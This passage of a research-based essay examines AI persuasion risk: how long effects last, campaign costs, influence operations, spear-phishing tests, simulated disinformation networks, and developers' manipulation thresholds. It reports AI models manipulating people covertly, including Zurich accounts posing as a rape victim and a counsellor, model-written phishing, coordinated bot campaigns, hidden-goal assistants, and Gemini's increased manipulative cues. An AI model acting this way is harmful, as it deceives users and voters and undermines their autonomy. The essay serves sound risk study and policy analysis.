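In the follow-ups described earlier, well under half of the change in political opinion remained after a month, and much less after five to ten months. The effects of a conversation do not seem to last longer than those of other kinds of persuasion. In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, some of the 5,198 participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to such benefits, the chat moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

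Corrections of factual beliefs may last longer. Huxiu describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo reduced 2,190 people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and measures.

Opposing messages could remove much of the remaining effect. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a correction more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversation, but participants received it within minutes. In an election, both sides can use the same models, and if they reach similar voters with similar skill, much of their influence will cancel out. A covert persuader has an advantage because rivals can't answer arguments they don't know about.

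### What a persuaded voter costs

A conversation with a model costs very little to produce, but a campaign must also pay to find people willing to talk. Conversations in the tuition experiment raised support by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign would need nearly eight conversations to gain one supporter, and the total cost would depend mainly on how much it spends to recruit people for them.

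*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* included this expense in a simulation and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate supports the premise about cost, and newer models may lower the figure because they are more persuasive. But the paper also concludes that traditional campaigning is much easier to expand. A campaign can buy another million views of an advertisement at a fairly predictable price, but another million chatbot conversations may cost more per conversation than the first thousand, because the people who accept a dollar to talk to a chatbot are the easiest to recruit.

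### Which factor matters most

In this invented example, a campaign has a model text one million voters. One in a hundred has a proper conversation, which raises support in that group by 10 percentage points, and 40% of the rise remains on election day. The campaign gains

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 400 supporters.

The table shows how the result changes.

| Scenario | Share who engage | Shift (percentage points) | Share remaining | Supporters gained |
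|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 10 | 40% | 400 |
| The model is twice as persuasive | 1% | 20 | 40% | 800 |
| The effect doesn't fade | 1% | 10 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many people engage | 10% | 10 | 40% | 4,000 |
| An assistant that all the voters already use argues covertly | 100% | 1 | 40% | 4,000 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but engagement has the most room to grow. It could rise a hundredfold from 1%, while the share remaining could rise only two and a half times. The shift could in principle rise tenfold, but probably won't. Robb Willer, a sociologist quoted by Huxiu, thinks people's persuadability is closer to its ceiling than its floor.

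The last row uses the one-point effect from the eight-week experiment. A tiny effect on everyone can match a much larger effect on the few who agree to talk. To equal a covert assistant that reaches everyone, an open campaign would have to get about 5% of people into a conversation according to that experiment's percentage-point figures (1/21), or about 9% according to the figures in standard deviations (0.034/0.36). The chatbots that texted voters or recruited on Facebook reached 1–2%. This comparison assumes that the one-point effect is real and that both effects fade at the same rate.

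In practice the factors also affect one another. People who answer a campaign's texts may already support its candidate, so there would be less opinion to change. A larger payment would bring in more people, but they might be less attentive.

### The missing traces

Tadepalli argues that if models were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, there should be signs of it by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, with Republicans spending about 90% of it. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

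The election is weak evidence about persuasive conversations, because the money paid for advertisements and a polling error can have many causes. A modest effect would also be too small to see in the results. Four points among a million voters is 40,000 people, a hundred times the 400 gained in the starting example. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but not against a small one that could decide a close race.

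Tadepalli's explanation is more convincing than the election evidence. Participants in an experiment have volunteered their attention, often have no strong opinion, and tend to trust the model, while persuaders in the real world have to compete for attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that being persuasive is the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an established opinion is harder still.

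The research organisation Forethought published a more mixed assessment. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AIs are between an average person and an average professional in persuasive ability. This estimate is lower than one based on the contest with debaters would be, partly because it covers a wider set of skills, such as building relationships, capturing attention and influencing large groups. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments, but is moderately uncertain about this.

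Linch's strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on ChangeMyView, in which researchers from Zurich had a model post replies through anonymous accounts without telling the forum's users. The accounts did better at changing minds than 98% of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments only at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The Zurich accounts freely used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

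After a backlash, the researchers abandoned the study. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the accounts' tactics and argues that requiring AI accounts to identify themselves would not be enough. It calls for audits of how a model makes itself seem credible.

The Zurich result shows that a model can persuade people who haven't signed up for an experiment. But people on ChangeMyView post their opinions because they want others to challenge them, so the model didn't have to get them to engage with opposing arguments. We can't infer much from the result about what the same accounts could achieve among people who just want to read the news.

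### Other explanations for the weak traces

Campaigns may have been slow to adopt the technology. Many were only experimenting with chatbots in 2026, and some did so reluctantly. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that using them was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. If slow adoption is the reason, the effects should grow as campaigns learn which voters reply and what keeps them talking. If the reason is instead low engagement, wider adoption would not fix it, and voters might reply even less once such texts became common.

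Researchers may also be missing successful operations, since the ones they catch are probably the clumsiest. This is hard to rule out, but if an operation changed millions of votes, surveys and election results should show something unusual even if its accounts stayed hidden.

The most plausible reply is that influence is moving into the assistants people already use, where it needs no new audience and may leave no public posts to detect. The evidence for this is mixed. One experiment found a strong effect on which book people chose, and another found a very small effect on a political opinion. Neither tested the effect of years of use and the trust people might build up in a real assistant. The reply also concerns a different persuader. A campaign can buy advertisements or text messages, but only the assistant's developer, or someone who has altered the assistant, can give it a hidden goal.

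### Influence operations

OpenAI's first report on covert political campaigns, published in 2024, described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Later operations did somewhat better. In October 2026, according to *The Record*, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The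 operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

The parts that spread did so through an apparently respectable institution and existing news outlets, not because a model wrote especially persuasive comments. This fits the view that reach is the main obstacle, but it also shows that a determined persuader can get around that obstacle with ordinary deception. An official denial shows that a claim attracted attention, but it doesn't show whether people believed the claim.

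### Phishing

Fraud aimed at individuals needs far less engagement than a political campaign. A phishing email, which tries to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, can succeed with a single click. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails that models had written for particular people, and 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails had a click rate of 12%.

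These figures are imprecise because the experiment had only 101 participants across all groups. The generic emails differed from the others in quality as well as tailoring, so we can't tell from the gap how much the personal details contributed. A click also does less harm than a stolen password. Even so, the experiment is a better guide to fraud than the political studies, because it measured whether people acted on an unexpected message. Fraud also doesn't require a lasting change of opinion.

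### Simulating a whole campaign

Researchers can't ethically run a disinformation campaign to measure its effects, so some simulate one. In *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong and colleagues built an artificial social network of 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, accounts that worked for a campaign. A manager privately sent the operators guidance. The campaign moved through ten phases, from studying the population to spreading its messages and adapting them. For comparison, the researchers ran the same network without the operators or the manager.

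A post can affect a simulated civilian only if it appears in that civilian's view of the network and the civilian encounters it. A model judge then rates how relevant and persuasive the post is and in which direction it pushes opinion. The change in the civilian's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, is the product of several numbers, including the judge's ratings, the civilian's trust in the source and a discount for repeated posts.

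The researchers ran each design 13 times. Compared with the network without operators, the campaign raised both trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three effects were statistically significant, which only means that the simulation produced them consistently. Its formula already makes opinions change when a trusted source shares a relevant and persuasive post. Doubling the rate at which opinions change in response to a post would probably increase the effects without any change in real people.

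Operators in the simulation also had unusually wide reach. There was one operator for every ten civilians, and about half the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator's account. OpenAI's first report suggests that few real operations come close to that. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate persuasion in the real world, and they present the system as a way to make assumptions explicit and test defences. Because it records separately whether a post was published, seen and believed, researchers could reduce the operators' reach to a realistic level and check how much of the effect remains.

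*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation of how operators work together. In it, 10 model-run accounts promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 simulated users. In some runs the operators knew only their shared goal. In others they also knew who their teammates were, or met regularly to vote on a strategy. Knowing their teammates made them coordinate almost as closely as voting did. They shared one another's posts, repeated similar messages and spread the hashtag sooner. Such a campaign might need little human management, but the audience was also made up of language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would notice the hashtag or care about it.

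## How developers and regulators use the results

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether the model is persuasive enough to need extra safeguards. Some companies decide this using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to an action such as adding safeguards or holding the model back.

### What a threshold needs

A persuasion test can support a threshold only if it specifies a harm, a baseline and how large an increase over that baseline would matter. Suppose a developer fears that a model could talk people out of their savings, and 60 of 1,000 volunteers in a test send money to the model's fake charity. The developer also needs to know how many would have sent money to someone using an ordinary scam script. If the script would have worked on 50, the model adds little to what criminals can already do. If the script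 would have worked on only 10, the model is six times as effective, and the developer has to estimate how much harm that would do outside the test.

How much harm counts as severe varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A scam that took $10,000 from each victim would need 20 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, has a lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. The same scam would reach $1 billion after 100,000 victims, but it's debatable whether 100,000 separate conversations are a single incident.

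### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which has the current wording, calls such thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches this one if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, enough that it would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a model that is no more manipulative than its predecessor can still reach the threshold.

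The company also sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company can still release a model that reaches the critical level, but only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It bases that judgment partly on a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and may also consider what rival models can already do.

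The framework describes the manipulation level as exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, on the grounds that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. In April 2026, the company added lower levels for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons and loss of human control but not manipulation.

The threshold also leaves out some of what makes manipulation wrong. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers harmful outcomes but not harm in the process of persuasion. A model that often bypassed people's reasoning without causing large-scale harm would stay below the threshold.

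Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the newer model's largest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 20% of people in a comparison group without AI changed their belief, the odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would mean odds of 0.9 for people in the AI group, so about 47% of them (0.9/1.9) would change their belief. That would be a large effect, but the company doesn't say what odds ratio would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

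The newest report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), is much longer, with about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on independent external testing. But its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only cyberattacks and weapons, so they don't measure how easily a user could get around safeguards against manipulation.

### The Gemini 3 Pro evaluation

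How useful a release test is depends on its targets and tasks, whether it separates a model's willingness to persuade from its ability to do so, and whether it tests how the model plans strategies. In the main test of Gemini 3 Pro, the targets were 610 people in Britain who had agreed to take part in a study. Google DeepMind recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot and 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The threshold concerns high-stakes contexts, and the result may not apply to an official making a decision or a lonely person who trusts the chatbot.

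The task was to change an opinion through conversation. The researchers also measured whether participants were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The test did not cover fraud or persuasion over several weeks.

Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had significantly more effect than the flashcards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, though a test of this size could miss a modest improvement.

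The evaluation partly separated the model's ability to manipulate from its tendency to do so. To measure ability, the researchers told the model which position to argue for and described manipulative techniques it could use. In a separate test of tendency, another chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, and the researchers instructed Gemini either only to help or to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro under both instructions. The company found no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective, which fits the weak link between cues and outcomes in the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues.

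Gemini's tendency to refuse or hold back could still have affected the measure of its ability to manipulate people. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI requires tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Google DeepMind does not describe using such a version in its manipulation tests. If safety training made Gemini argue less persuasively than it could, someone who removed that training might get a more persuasive model than the one the company tested.

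Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few openly harmful replies. This is evidence of how willing the model is to write harmful content, but it is little help in judging how well the model can persuade, since a polite, factual message can persuade people of something harmful.

The evaluation did not test strategy planning separately. The model could adapt during the conversation, so any planning would have contributed to the result. But the researchers did not score its strategies, compare versions with and without information about the target, or check whether it looked for the person's weaknesses. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was not much more persuasive than its predecessor in a conversation with a volunteer, but weak evidence about how persuasive a model would be if it had a detailed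 profile of one person and a month to persuade them.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and partly brought it back

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. The company rated its models from low to critical in each category, using tests such as MakeMePay and MakeMeSay for persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if the model's rating was medium or lower after safeguards. By April 2025, its recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

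That month, OpenAI removed the category. The new version tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe by the company's definition.
- The harm was not already possible, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

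OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where content came from.

OpenAI's framework has a second list, of research categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but that the company can't yet measure rigorously. Persuasion isn't on that list either, so difficulty of measurement can't be the only reason OpenAI left it out. The company apparently also doubted that persuasion could do enough harm. Two of the research categories still cover parts of the subject. The one for long-term autonomy mentions successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information, and another includes deceiving the systems that oversee a model.

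OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures in place of the persuasion category: the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. These can stop some manipulation, but none commits the company to measuring a new model's persuasiveness before release.

OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. The document also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three risks and divides each into three tiers of capability, but it gives no estimates or tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release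 may work better than testing models beforehand.

OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the older framework, as it explained when it published the new one (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's different treatment of cyber capabilities and persuasion matters when a model improves suddenly. In August 2026, after testing a coming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The framework requires safeguards for a critical capability even during development. An equally sudden jump in persuasion would not trigger that rule, and the company might not notice it before release.

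### Anthropic and xAI

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on severe risks, Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it made no commitments about them because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic relies more on rules for users. When it revised these in 2025, it allowed more political writing but still forbade deceiving voters and targeting them for campaigns.

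xAI, by contrast, includes manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) places it beside weapons and cyberattacks under the company's own risk framework.

A formal threshold for manipulation doesn't ensure that a model will refuse to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up to the research by Kowal and colleagues, tested three newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users of plainly harmful things. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor, although its developer was the only one of the three with such a threshold. This is possible because the threshold depends mainly on how well a model persuades, whereas the follow-up measured whether it would try.

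### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament worried that a draft of the code downgraded manipulation (Fortune, 2025). The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

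The code defines the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or a few people who make important decisions. The code emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't detect. OpenAI's definition mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, but not individual decision-makers.

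Under the code, companies should also define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. Google DeepMind's critical level resembles such a tier, although the company doesn't publish the score that would trigger an alert. OpenAI's document has no measurable tier for manipulation.

### Whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks

Persuasion usually does harm gradually, through the choices of many people, so rules designed around a single disaster suit it poorly. Its effects also depend on how many people it reaches, and a test before release can't predict whether a propagandist will find an audience. After release, a company that monitors its accounts can see who is running a campaign and shut it down. One safety researcher told Fortune that handling the risk through terms of service was reasonable, partly because the risk is hard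 to test before release. The weak agreement between existing tests supports this view, since a developer could make the same model pass or fail by choosing a different test.

A threshold could also make models less useful. Models seem to persuade people most reliably by giving them a lot of relevant information, which users want them to do. A developer that lowered a model's persuasion score to stay under the threshold might mostly make the model worse at explaining things.

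Usage rules work only if the company can see how its model is used. Once a developer publishes a model that anyone can download, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS-120B, it can't monitor the users or take the model back, so testing before release is its last chance to find a problem. Even when a model stays on the company's servers, monitoring can catch misuse too late. The Russian campaign that OpenAI reported in October 2026 had already drawn official denials by then. Usage rules offer no protection when the developer itself gives an assistant a hidden goal.

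It is less clear whether the harm can be undone. In experiments, most changes of political opinion fade within months, and a quick correction can reverse a false belief. But a person may vote, send money or refuse treatment before the belief fades. People who don't know they have been influenced also have no reason to look for a correction.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing rules, instead of a core risk. That would be sensible if someone still measured the capability. A company can test how persuasive each new model is and publish the result without promising to block a release at a particular score. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind representative describing new tests with human participants,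 so such testing is practical for at least one large developer. Monitoring can show who misuses a model and how far their messages travel, but measuring how many people the model persuaded requires a comparison with people who never saw the messages.
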